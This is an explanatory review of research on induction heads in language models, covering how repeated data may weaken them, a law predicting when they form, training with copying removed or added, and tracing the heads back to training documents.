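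Hernandez and colleagues tried this on their two-layer models and report in an appendix that it did not reveal how repetition had disrupted the induction heads. This isn't strong evidence against displacement, since the cause might be spread over many small changes. But the only test that looked inside the damaged models for the cause did not support the hypothesis.

The link between prefix matching and copying is also too weak to support the argument. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component, which gives them another way to copy besides induction heads. At 1.7 billion parameters and a sequence length of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, yet they copied random sequences better.

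Even without such a component, a model can learn to copy despite a lower prefix-matching score. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) used a penalty to discourage prefix matching during training. At two settings of the penalty, the score fell, but the models still learned to continue repeated random tokens.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that changing the training data moved induction scores in the same direction across most heads of a 14-million-parameter model. In a 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened a lot while others grew stronger. A fall in the average induction score could therefore mean that every induction head got weaker, or that a few collapsed and others partly made up for them. Displacement could take either form, and the two would affect copying differently.

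The linear regression that Chudnovsky and colleagues studied has a similar loss peak but no attention heads, so the peak isn't independent evidence for displacement either.

### A toy model that swaps a feature for a memorised example

Displacement is easier to see in a much simpler network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct its input. Each input had 10,000 features, and each feature was zero 99.9% of the time. In the simplest version, the network had to compress all 10,000 features into two numbers.

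With little training data, the network stored individual examples and spaced them evenly around a polygon in its two-dimensional hidden space. With plenty of data, it mostly stored five features, arranged as a pentagon, and ignored the rest. Those features helped it reconstruct new inputs. Test loss was highest at intermediate amounts of data.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, tested repeated data in an extension published with the article. He trained the network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The finished network stored that example in place of one of its five general features. An example repeated only two or three times had no such effect.

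This is what displacement predicts, and it is visible in the network's weights. But the network had room for only about five things, so storing one more would almost inevitably displace another. A language model has far more room and can store many associations that rarely interfere with each other. The network also had no attention, so it could not form anything like an induction head.

Later work casts some doubt on the toy result. In its *Circuits Updates* (2023), Anthropic reported that the network's confusing behaviour at intermediate amounts of data was partly a failure of optimisation. With better-chosen learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. The general features were therefore probably not the best solution at Jermyn's 30,000 examples, and the swap he saw may depend on training that failed to find the better one.

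### More direct tests of competition

Stored facts, at least, do compete for capacity in language models. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models with 35 million parameters learned facts about 15,000 invented people. Models trained on biographies alone reached 83.8% accuracy on them. When the same facts also appeared as questions and answers, biography accuracy fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions stayed near 100%. With separate tokens for the two formats, biography accuracy was 51.5%.

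The experiment controls how much the model has to store, so researchers can observe what it loses as it nears capacity. No comparable experiment exists yet for induction heads. One could increase the amount of memorised text in steps, record when the heads weaken, and then check whether they recover in a larger model. They should recover if memorisation displaces them because the model lacks capacity.

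Another approach would be to reserve neurons for memorised text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a training method that steers the memorisation of repeated sequences into such neurons. In a test on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, one sequence appeared every 40 training steps. Standard models kept forgetting part of it and relearning it, while models with reserved neurons retained it more steadily. If memorised text displaces induction heads, reserving neurons for it should protect copying at the repeat count that otherwise harms copying most. If copying still suffered, lack of space would seem a poor explanation.

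There is also some evidence that the two kinds of learning develop side by side. *Don't Forget!* (2026) tracked memorisation during the training of the openly released Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the components used for memorising, including an attention head in the first layer, formed early, as the models' grasp of grammar was levelling off. This weighs against the idea that memorising must come at the expense of generalising. It doesn't rule out displacement at particular repeat counts, because those models did not train on a pool chosen to do the most damage.

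### No repeat in newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the induction-head measurement in newer models. Chudnovsky and colleagues came closest by recreating the loss peak in models with 3 to 14 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Every model had enough layers to form induction heads, but they measured only loss and cited the 2022 result for the effect on induction heads.

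Researchers still measure induction heads in new models, but for other purposes. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks the average prefix-matching score of the top 2% of heads through training to compare ways of building a model. Aoyama and colleagues vary repetition within a context but not across training.

Repeating the 2022 experiments would require only existing prefix-matching and copying tests, run on models like those of Chudnovsky and colleagues, with and without the repeated documents. This would be worth doing because the 2022 runs did not have token budgets that fit the size of the model, and induction heads may hold up better or worse with budgets that do.

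## How repeated word pairs within a context make induction heads form

Copying from the context lowers a model's loss only if words recur there in the same order. Such repeats were therefore an obvious candidate for the cause of induction heads, but nobody knew how many were needed or how to predict when the heads would form. Olsson and colleagues had seen them form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, a range that overviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still give. Aoyama and Wilcox later found that they formed at points ranging from 64 million to 2 billion tokens. In work first posted in November 2025, Aoyama and colleagues trained several dozen models to find out what affects the timing.

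### Varying one setting at a time

Most of Aoyama and colleagues' models were small versions of GPT-2, with two layers, eight attention heads per layer and 50 million parameters. Each model trained for one pass through 1 billion tokens of English web text. Each update to a model's weights uses a batch of text chunks. The batch size is the number of chunks and the context size is the number of tokens in each, so their product is the number of tokens per update. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 with the context size held at 1,024, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 with the batch size held at 16.

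They recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each of 30 checkpoints. The score typically stayed flat, rose abruptly and then levelled off. They fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the point where the first two lines meet as the moment when induction heads form.

With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads formed after fewer updates but more total tokens, because each update used more text.

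Longer contexts also made the rise steeper. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. This can be hard to see in the raw scores, because chance alone gives high scores in such short contexts. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a score would have to reach 0.72 at four tokens, or 0.16 at 16, to be distinguishable from chance.

More than 95% of chunks this short contain no repeated word pair. But a short context also means few tokens per update, so either the lack of repeats or the smaller updates could explain the missing heads. To separate these explanations, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size, set the context size to 64 and varied only the share of chunks with no repeated pairs. With more repeats, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but the heads did not clearly form earlier or later.

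They changed the share by selecting natural chunks, which keeps the sentences intact. But chunks without repeats may also differ in topic or style, which could account for some of the effect. Masking the repeated pairs out of the loss would be a tighter control because the text would stay the same.

### A law for when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from the Pythia family. With batch size $B$ and context size $C$, the number of updates before induction heads form is

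$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Multiplying by the tokens per update, $BC$, gives the number of training tokens:

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. (The paper also gives it as 750,000, which doesn't match the fitted exponent.) Two examples, which are this formula worked through and not measurements, show how far the moment can move:

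- For $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, the formula gives $574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9$, or about 46 million tokens. That is about 2,800 updates.
- For $B = 1{,}024$ and $C = 2{,}048$, the settings of the Pythia models, it gives $574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1$, or about 0.8 billion tokens. That is only about 390 updates.

When the batch size doubles, induction heads form after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. When the context size doubles, they form after 35% fewer updates but only 30% more tokens. If tokens per update were all that mattered, the two changes would have the same effect, so longer contexts seem to help in some further way. However, an earlier version of the paper had nearly equal exponents for the two, 0.51 and 0.56, so the difference may not be reliable.

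On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.98. This slightly overstates the law's accuracy, because both counts include the factor $BC$, which is known before training starts. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. They did this five times, with a different seven each time, and the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

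They also trained six of the configurations with two more random seeds. The results appear to be base-10 logarithms, and converting them gives the observed figures below.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted by the law | Updates observed, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
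| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The law predicts the overall trend correctly but can be off by a third or more. Differences between random seeds explain little of this error, since they typically moved the result by 2% to 16%. The largest error is at the longest context, where induction heads formed much later than predicted.

Model size had no significant effect on the number of updates needed. Its fitted exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. This interval doesn't rule out an effect, since at its two ends a model 100 times larger would need 45% fewer updates or 78% more. The models ranged from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, although the paper describes this as more than three orders of magnitude.

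*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that induction heads formed at 23 billion tokens in a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, much later than the law predicts. For OLMo's roughly 4 million tokens per update and a context size of 2,048 or 4,096, the law predicts a little over 1 billion tokens. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the study used only ten checkpoints per model, spaced further apart as training went on, and may have used a different criterion for when a head counts as formed.

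### Frequency and reliability

A repeated word gives the model a chance to copy, but copying helps only if the same word follows it again. Aoyama and colleagues therefore measure two things. Frequency is the share of tokens in a context that have already occurred there. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If $c(w)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in a context of length $n$, and $c(b)$ the number of times word pair $b$ occurs, then

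$$\text{frequency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0), \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}.$$

Take the invented sentence "Mr Dursley left and Mrs Dursley saw Mr Dursley leave", with one token per word:

| Repeated token | What followed it before | What follows it now | Would copying work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "Dursley" | left | saw | No |
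| Second "Mr" | Dursley | Dursley | Yes |
| Third "Dursley" | left, saw | leave | No |

Three of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.3. Copying works for one of the three, so the reliability is about 0.33.

Both frequency and reliability rise with context size. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for training, 32-token chunks have an average frequency of 0.10 and an average reliability of 0.05, and induction heads were weak or absent at that length. Induction heads did form at 64 tokens, where the averages are 0.17 and 0.07. At 1,024 tokens, the averages are 0.46 and 0.14. Reliability also depends on the source of the text. In the Pile, it is 0.35 for 64-token chunks, five times as high as in the web text.

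Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text so they could set frequency and reliability directly. They counted how often each token follows another in real English, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, and sampled new sequences from those counts while forcing repeats at chosen rates. They then trained models on many combinations of the two rates.

A fairly clear boundary separated the combinations of frequency and reliability that produced induction heads from those that did not. Along this boundary, higher reliability can make up for lower frequency, and vice versa. Prefix matching was very strong when frequency was above 0.1 and reliability above 0.5, while a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 was close to the boundary.

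A rough calculation suggests that about one useful repeat in every 64 tokens is enough to reach that boundary, in both natural and artificial text. The generator forced repeats only in the second half of each 64-token context, so rates of 0.1 and 0.3 give $32 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 \approx 1$ repeated pair per context. The averages for real 64-token chunks give $64 \times 0.17 \times 0.07 \approx 0.8$.

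The boundary is less sharp when measured by whether the model predicts the next token correctly. Some models near the boundary had strong induction heads but often failed to make the repeated token their top prediction. With both rates at 0.9, prefix matching was very strong, but the best head contributed less to the correct token's logit than in models trained with less repetition.

Besides frequency and reliability, the distance between repeats also matters. If a word always recurs the same number of places later, a model can learn to look that many places back without matching the word. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that the variety of these distances in the training data determines whether a transformer learns an induction head or this positional shortcut.

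Features of a document other than repeated word pairs also affect induction heads. In one test in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, documents picked for their estimated influence on induction heads had a stronger effect than comparable documents with the same word pairs inserted.

### Languages with and without grammar

Real text has other regularities that might encourage copying, and the artificial text above inherited some of them from English. Aoyama and colleagues therefore built synthetic languages in which they could switch three properties on or off:

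- **Local dependency:** each token affects which token is likely to come next.
- **Categories:** tokens fall into groups with similar continuations, much as nouns tend to appear before the same kinds of word.
- **Word frequencies:** the overall frequencies are uniform, bell-shaped or Zipfian. In a Zipfian distribution, as in real languages, a few words are very common and most are rare.

They kept the average unpredictability of the next token close to that of English, so that no language was much easier to predict than another.

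When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, local dependency was enough for induction heads to form, regardless of the language's other properties. At 0.1 and 0.3, near the boundary, they formed only in the language that combined local dependency, categories and Zipfian word frequencies. Natural language has all three, which may help explain why models trained on it form induction heads with so few repeats. It is still unclear why categories and rare words would help, and the published abstract says only that they "appear to modulate" the outcome.

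In the languages without local dependency, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with plenty of repeats. The models still learned to complete repeated pairs, and some heads contributed strongly to predicting the right token. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these heads may copy in some other way.

### Three numbers that make an induction head

These experiments relate the data to the outcome but don't explain how training builds the circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input is a list of items with labels, such as "cat 7, dog 2, fish 5", followed by one of those items repeated, and the model has to give that item's label. The items and labels are random vectors that change with every example, so there is nothing to memorise.

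The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a shared residual stream. Even a small version has thousands of weights, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible examples, and that the data have no preferred direction.

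In experiments, only three of these 19 effective parameters grew large, and together they form an induction head:

1. $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item just before it.
2. $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
3. $\gamma$, in the output layer, turns the retrieved label into the prediction.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed just as before, and even slightly faster.

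The parameters emerge in reverse order. At first, attention spreads evenly over the list, so the model retrieves an average of everything in it. This average contains a little of the right label, which is enough to make $\gamma$ grow. Attending to the right label helps only after $\gamma$ has grown, so $\beta$ grows next. Once both have grown, linking each label to its item helps the model a lot, so $\alpha$ grows last.

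This takes longer when the list is longer. With $n$ pairs, $\gamma$ initially grows at a rate of about $1/n$, while $\beta$ grows at about $\gamma/(2n^2)$ because both attention layers are still diluting the signal. Doubling the list therefore doubles the time $\gamma$ takes to grow but quadruples the time the whole induction head takes to form. The proof of this timing needs further assumptions, including that only the three parameters can change and that the answer is always in the last pair.

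This seems to contradict the law for real text, in which induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. The toy task differs because it has only one prediction per example, so extra pairs only add distractions. In real text, extra tokens also add more predictions to learn from and more repeated pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues suspect that in real text too, distraction eventually outweighs the benefits of larger updates and more repeats. Those benefits may level off, while finding the right earlier token keeps getting harder. This would fit the late result at 2,048 tokens in the table above, as well as further runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where induction heads again formed later at the long end of the range. Aoyama and colleagues present this only as a plausible explanation, but if it is right, the law holds only for short and moderate contexts.

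### What the law leaves out

These results do not measure the effect of showing a model the same passage in many separate updates. Every GPT-2 model in the study went through its text once, and the study did not vary how many times a passage was repeated. The law's only inputs are batch size and context size, so its prediction is the same however many duplicates the corpus contains.

Frequency and reliability can't fill this gap because both are measured within a single context. A software licence has the same frequency and reliability in each file whether it appears in one file or thousands. The two measures also don't account for memorisation. A name that recurs in a memorised passage still counts as a reliable repeat, even though the model can already predict it from its weights. Heavy duplication could therefore make copying from the context less useful without changing either measure.

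The law predicts only when induction heads begin to form, not how strong they are at the end of training. Hernandez and colleagues measured the damage from repeated data in finished models. In a model trained on repeated data, induction heads could begin to form when the law predicts and still end up weaker, so the law neither supports nor contradicts that result.

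## Training with the reward for copying removed or increased

Aoyama and colleagues varied how often word pairs repeat by choosing different text. Kerem Şahin and colleagues ran a stricter test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They kept the text the same and stopped training the model on the words it could have copied. They call the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

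The aim was to test whether induction heads enable in-context learning in general. The 2022 results suggested that they do, because the heads appear just as models begin to benefit much more from their context.

### Which tokens stop counting

Under HAPAX, the model still reads every token. A token drops out of the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. In this invented sentence, with one token per word, bold type marks the tokens that don't count:

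> the old clock stopped so Anna took the **old** **clock** to the **old** town

The pair "the old" occurs three times, so "old" drops out on its last two appearances. "Old clock" occurs twice, so the later "clock" drops out too. The later uses of "the" still count because "took the" and "to the" are new pairs. If $U$ is the set of positions that count, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

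The rule amounts to mild training against copying, because it still penalises copying where it fails but no longer rewards it where it works. At the last "old", for example, an induction head would raise the probability of "clock", but the next word is "town", which still counts towards the loss. Consistent with this, the HAPAX model got worse during training at repeating passages of ordinary text that it had just read.

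### Copying falls, and random masking does not explain it

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models, one normally and one with HAPAX. They trained both on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, about twice the usual number for models of that size, using the settings of the Pythia models. HAPAX removed 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) from the loss.

To measure copying, they gave the models 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether the models predicted the last one. Poor copying might simply mean that a model had fewer tokens to learn from. They therefore trained a control model that masked the same number of positions in each context, chosen at random. At step 5,000, after about 10 billion tokens, the three models compared as follows:

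| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Losing almost a third of the training signal made no real difference to copying by itself, so HAPAX's effect on copying must come from which tokens it removed. If the extra loss of 1.09 nats falls entirely on the 31.7% of tokens that copying could predict, it averages about 3.4 nats for each of them, which makes the right token about 30 times less likely. At the two positions where Şahin and colleagues checked tokens that copying can't predict, the HAPAX model did slightly better than the normal one.

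Some copying seems to have returned later. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the normal model's, or about 32% if the normal model was still at about 94%.

At some point, 12 of the normal model's 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one head did under HAPAX, and it developed gradually over 1,800 steps instead of suddenly. Many of the remaining heads attended to the right token without promoting it. Among the ten heads with the highest scores, six made the right token less likely under HAPAX, compared with two in the normal model.

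One likely reason some prefix matching survived is that previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a split word, and later heads can use their output. Şahin and colleagues tested this by taking the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserting it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five in the finished model, so the random starting weights may partly determine which heads become induction heads.

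Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads in a model with 160 million parameters by resetting the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3. Copying still lowered the loss, so training rebuilt the heads, and the model ended up with about three times as many as usual.

### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

The main test used 34 tasks in which the model had to produce an answer of its own. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it had to continue with "Cairo". Each prompt had five worked examples.

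Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples anyway. For instance, naming the instrument a musician plays has only four possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by repeating one from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues therefore also ran every task with the right answer kept out of the examples.

| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
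|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying longer passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| **All 34** | **20.6%** | **19.5%** | **15.1%** | **22.1%** |

The normal model's narrow lead in the ordinary test comes entirely from the three classification tasks. Without them, the normal model averages about 18.8% and the HAPAX model about 20.4%.

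However, keeping the answer out also biases the test, in favour of a model that avoids copying. This would explain why the HAPAX model's average rises from 19.5% to 22.1% even though the prompts become less informative. The effect is most obvious in a later pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the HAPAX model's score for judging whether a text is positive or negative was 28.8% in the ordinary test and 86.7% with the answer kept out. With only two labels, all five examples then carry the wrong one, so a model that merely avoids labels it has just seen will always be right.

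The fairest comparison is therefore on word forms and translation, where keeping the answer out changes almost nothing. The HAPAX model did better on both. For example, it turned 78.2% of present-tense verbs into the past tense, compared with 55.3% for the normal model. Both models scored low on translation.

HAPAX did hurt performance on tasks where the answer closely resembles a word in the prompt. When the task was to capitalise a word, the normal model scored 78.2% and the HAPAX model 59.0%. The HAPAX model was also generally worse at tasks that require picking a word out of the prompt. When the task was to choose the first of three listed words, it scored 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

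### Do induction heads lead to other in-context learning?

Evidence on how much induction heads matter in fully trained models is mixed. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite an experiment by Crosbie and Shutova (2025) in which disabling a small share of induction heads cut the benefit of worked examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples illustrate, such as naming capitals, matter more than induction heads.

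Disabling heads in a finished model can't show how the abilities develop, because a model might need induction heads early in training and stop depending on them later. Yin and Steinhardt also reported that some heads with high prefix-matching scores later became another type of head used for in-context learning, but that evidence was correlational.

HAPAX tests whether the sudden arrival of induction heads is a necessary stage, because it changes training itself. If the stage were necessary, removing it should prevent or delay the ability to do the other tasks, but neither happened. Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and disabling them still hurt performance. In two further normal runs and two further HAPAX runs, accuracy with the answer kept out stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose in both kinds of model together.

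The results also change how to interpret the jump that Olsson and colleagues saw in in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token. In the two further normal runs, this drop peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600, well before accuracy on the tasks began to rise. Under HAPAX it stayed near zero and then became negative. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it for their main models using only tokens that copying can't predict, the jump disappeared from the normal model and the two models no longer differed significantly. The jump therefore mostly reflects models learning to copy, and is weak evidence about anything else they learn from a prompt.

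A weaker form of the original claim could still be true, because HAPAX left one strong prefix-matching head and some copying, which may be all a model needs to learn the other tasks. Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that masks near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and cut copying by 89%. When the answer was kept out of the prompt, the resulting model averaged 12.8% on the 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. But it named capitals about as well (29.1% against 30.7%) and translated better (7.9% against 4.3%).

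The lower average might mean that the other tasks need more induction than this model had left. It might equally be the result of ignoring more than half of the training tokens, many of which copying could not have predicted. A control with the same amount of random masking could distinguish between these explanations, but Şahin and colleagues ran random masking only at the lower rate.

Normal models may also use the copying circuit for other tasks, even if they could learn those tasks without it. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX models' accuracy declined more gradually. The HAPAX models seem to rely less on a few heads to do the same tasks.

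The main result comes from one run of each kind. The two further pairs of runs used different hardware and a different number format, and stopped at 18,000 steps instead of 19,900. The random-masking control stopped at step 5,000, and Şahin and colleagues report its copying and loss but not its scores on the 34 tasks. The models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, with the HAPAX model ahead, 25.2% to 23.0%, in the ordinary test. Both model sizes are small by current standards, and accuracy on many tasks was too low to show whether harder kinds of in-context learning would also survive.

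### Adding copying practice to training

If removing the reward for copying does so little harm to other tasks, increasing it may not help them either. Sabry and Belz tested this by mixing copying exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In some other runs, the second half was in reverse order, and in others, each exercise used one of the two orders at random.

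At the start of training, each piece of natural text had a 50% chance of having an exercise placed before it, and this chance fell steadily towards zero over the run. Sabry and Belz trained models with 130 million, 500 million and a billion parameters on the Pile, three times each. Runs with and without exercises had the same number of training steps, so the exercises replaced some natural text. If each exercise filled its own training slot, exercises would have taken up between a fifth and a quarter of all slots.

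By "earlier" induction heads, Sabry and Belz mean heads in earlier layers of the finished model. In the smallest models, the first strong induction heads were about three layers lower with exercises than with natural text alone, and in the middle ones they were two layers lower. In the largest models, the heads were stronger and in lower layers with natural text alone. Sabry and Belz measured heads only at the end of training, so their results can't show whether the exercises made the heads form sooner.

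The paper's abstract states that the exercises reliably increased induction-head activity, but this doesn't hold at the largest size either. Sabry and Belz took the best-scoring head in each layer and counted how many had a positive score. They compared natural text with whichever kind of exercise had worked best at that size:

- At 130 million parameters, there were 3 such heads with natural text and 5 with exercises.
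- At 500 million, there were 7 and 8.
- At a billion, there were 12 and 6.

The extra practice did not make the models better at learning from examples. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were almost the same with and without it. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the billion-parameter model did best when trained on natural text alone.

Models of every size got worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest models and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest, equivalent to loss increases of about 0.17 and 0.06 nats. Reversed exercises worsened prediction about as much as forward ones, so the decline probably came from the exercises displacing natural text rather than from copying itself.

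### Did the added induction heads matter?

Sabry and Belz then disabled the strongest induction head in every layer and measured the change in score on the 19 tasks. For comparison, they also disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the results for natural text and for forward exercises, as a percentage of each model's own score.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads disabled | Natural text: random heads disabled | Exercises: induction heads disabled | Exercises: random heads disabled |
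|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Disabling induction heads always reduced performance more than disabling random ones, so the heads contribute to these tasks. Performance fell most in the models trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text leads a model to depend on a few induction heads, while copying exercises produce redundant heads that can compensate for each other. A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't show how much a model depends on a head.

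The general point is sound, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is less certain. Disabling random heads raised the smallest natural-text model's score by 17%, which suggests that the scores are noisy. The ranking also depends on how one uses the random control. At 500 million parameters, disabling induction heads lowered the natural-text model's score by 10.4 percentage points more than disabling random heads did. For the model with exercises, the difference was 14.1 points, which reverses the paper's ranking. At a billion parameters, the differences are 15.5 and 11.9 points, in line with the paper's conclusion.

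The exercises were also very artificial. In real text, a repeated phrase usually relates to the text around it, and a model has to learn when to repeat it. Training on random tokens teaches only the mechanics of copying, which these models already learn from natural text.

### Copying modules and models that struggle to copy

Two papers from late 2026 show how the need for induction heads depends on the design of the model. The built-in copying module in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, by Godey and Artzi, works by pointing to an earlier position and proposing the token found there. The final prediction blends the module's proposal with the model's usual output:

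$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}},$$

where the model sets $\lambda$ afresh for each token. Suppose the usual output gives the right token a probability of 0.02, the module gives it 0.95 and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The blend gives it about 0.76, even though the rest of the network has barely helped.

These models have few induction heads, and usually only one is strong, yet they copied random sequences almost perfectly at every length tested. A standard model of the same size did worse than uniform guessing when the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long. Training still rewards copying in these models, but the module can do most of it, so there is less pressure on the attention heads to learn it. Together with the HAPAX results, this suggests that induction heads form because copying lowers the loss and no other part of the model copies as well.

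Models with linear attention have the opposite problem. They compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size, which reduces the compute needed for long texts but makes copying harder to learn. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) had models read a 2,048-token passage and then immediately predict it, given the correct earlier tokens at each step. A standard transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly, but a linear-attention model managed only 56%. On passages twice as long, the linear-attention model did little better than if it had never read them.

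After training directly on copying, the same model reached 99.8% on the longer passages, so memory size was not the main obstacle. But its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%, too large a loss for this training to be a general remedy.

Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried a milder change during the last fifth of ordinary training. They copied stretches of whole sentences, averaging 64 tokens, to later points in the same context. Rare word pairs that the model could complete from earlier text rose from 1.7% to 2.86% of tokens. Across four kinds of linear attention, accuracy at extracting facts from documents improved by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

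Sabry and Belz's models gained nothing comparable from extra copying. One reason may be that standard transformers already learn to copy well from natural text, so they have less room to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because Lindqvist and Orvieto report that training aimed at recall helped standard transformers too. Their training repeated real sentences instead of random tokens, and it also gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. They tested mainly whether models could find information in a document, which is much closer to copying than most of the benchmarks Sabry and Belz used.

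## Tracing induction heads back to training documents

HAPAX and the copying exercises changed what training rewarded across the whole corpus, so they can't show which ordinary documents contribute most to the formation of induction heads. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan rank training samples by their estimated effect on a single attention head, then test the ranking by retraining the model with the top samples removed or duplicated.

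The ranking uses influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Chen and colleagues apply them to what one head does, rather than to the model's predictions, as researchers usually do.

### From one head to a ranking of samples

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the prefix-matching score of every head during training, choose a strong induction head, and find the stretch of training in which its score rises steeply.
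2. Limit the calculation to that head's own weights, which are the four matrices that produce its queries, keys, values and output.
3. Build a probe of the head's function. The model reads blocks of random tokens that repeat, and the probe adds up how much the head directly raises the logit of each token that copying would predict. (A table in the paper describes the probe as a log-probability instead.)
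4. Estimate, for every training sample in that stretch, how much the probe would change if the sample counted more.

The estimate for a sample $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla f,$$

where all derivatives are with respect to the head's weights. Each factor has a separate job:

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, a list of how fast that loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves weights against the gradient, hence the minus sign.
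- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the sample's push into an estimated movement of the weights. They move far where the loss is flat and very little where it is steeply curved, because there the rest of the data pulls them back.
- $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the probe, which converts that movement into a change in copying.

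As an invented example, suppose a model has a single weight. Raising it lowers the loss on a sample at a rate of 0.4, so the gradient is −0.4, and raises the probe at a rate of 0.5. The curvature is 2. The influence is then $-(-0.4) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.1$. It is positive, so giving this sample more emphasis in training should strengthen copying. If the curvature were 8, the influence would be only 0.025.

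### Why the inverse Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, a single head has about 197,000 weights, so the Hessian for that head alone has about 39 billion entries. Inverting a matrix that large for each head would take far too much computation.

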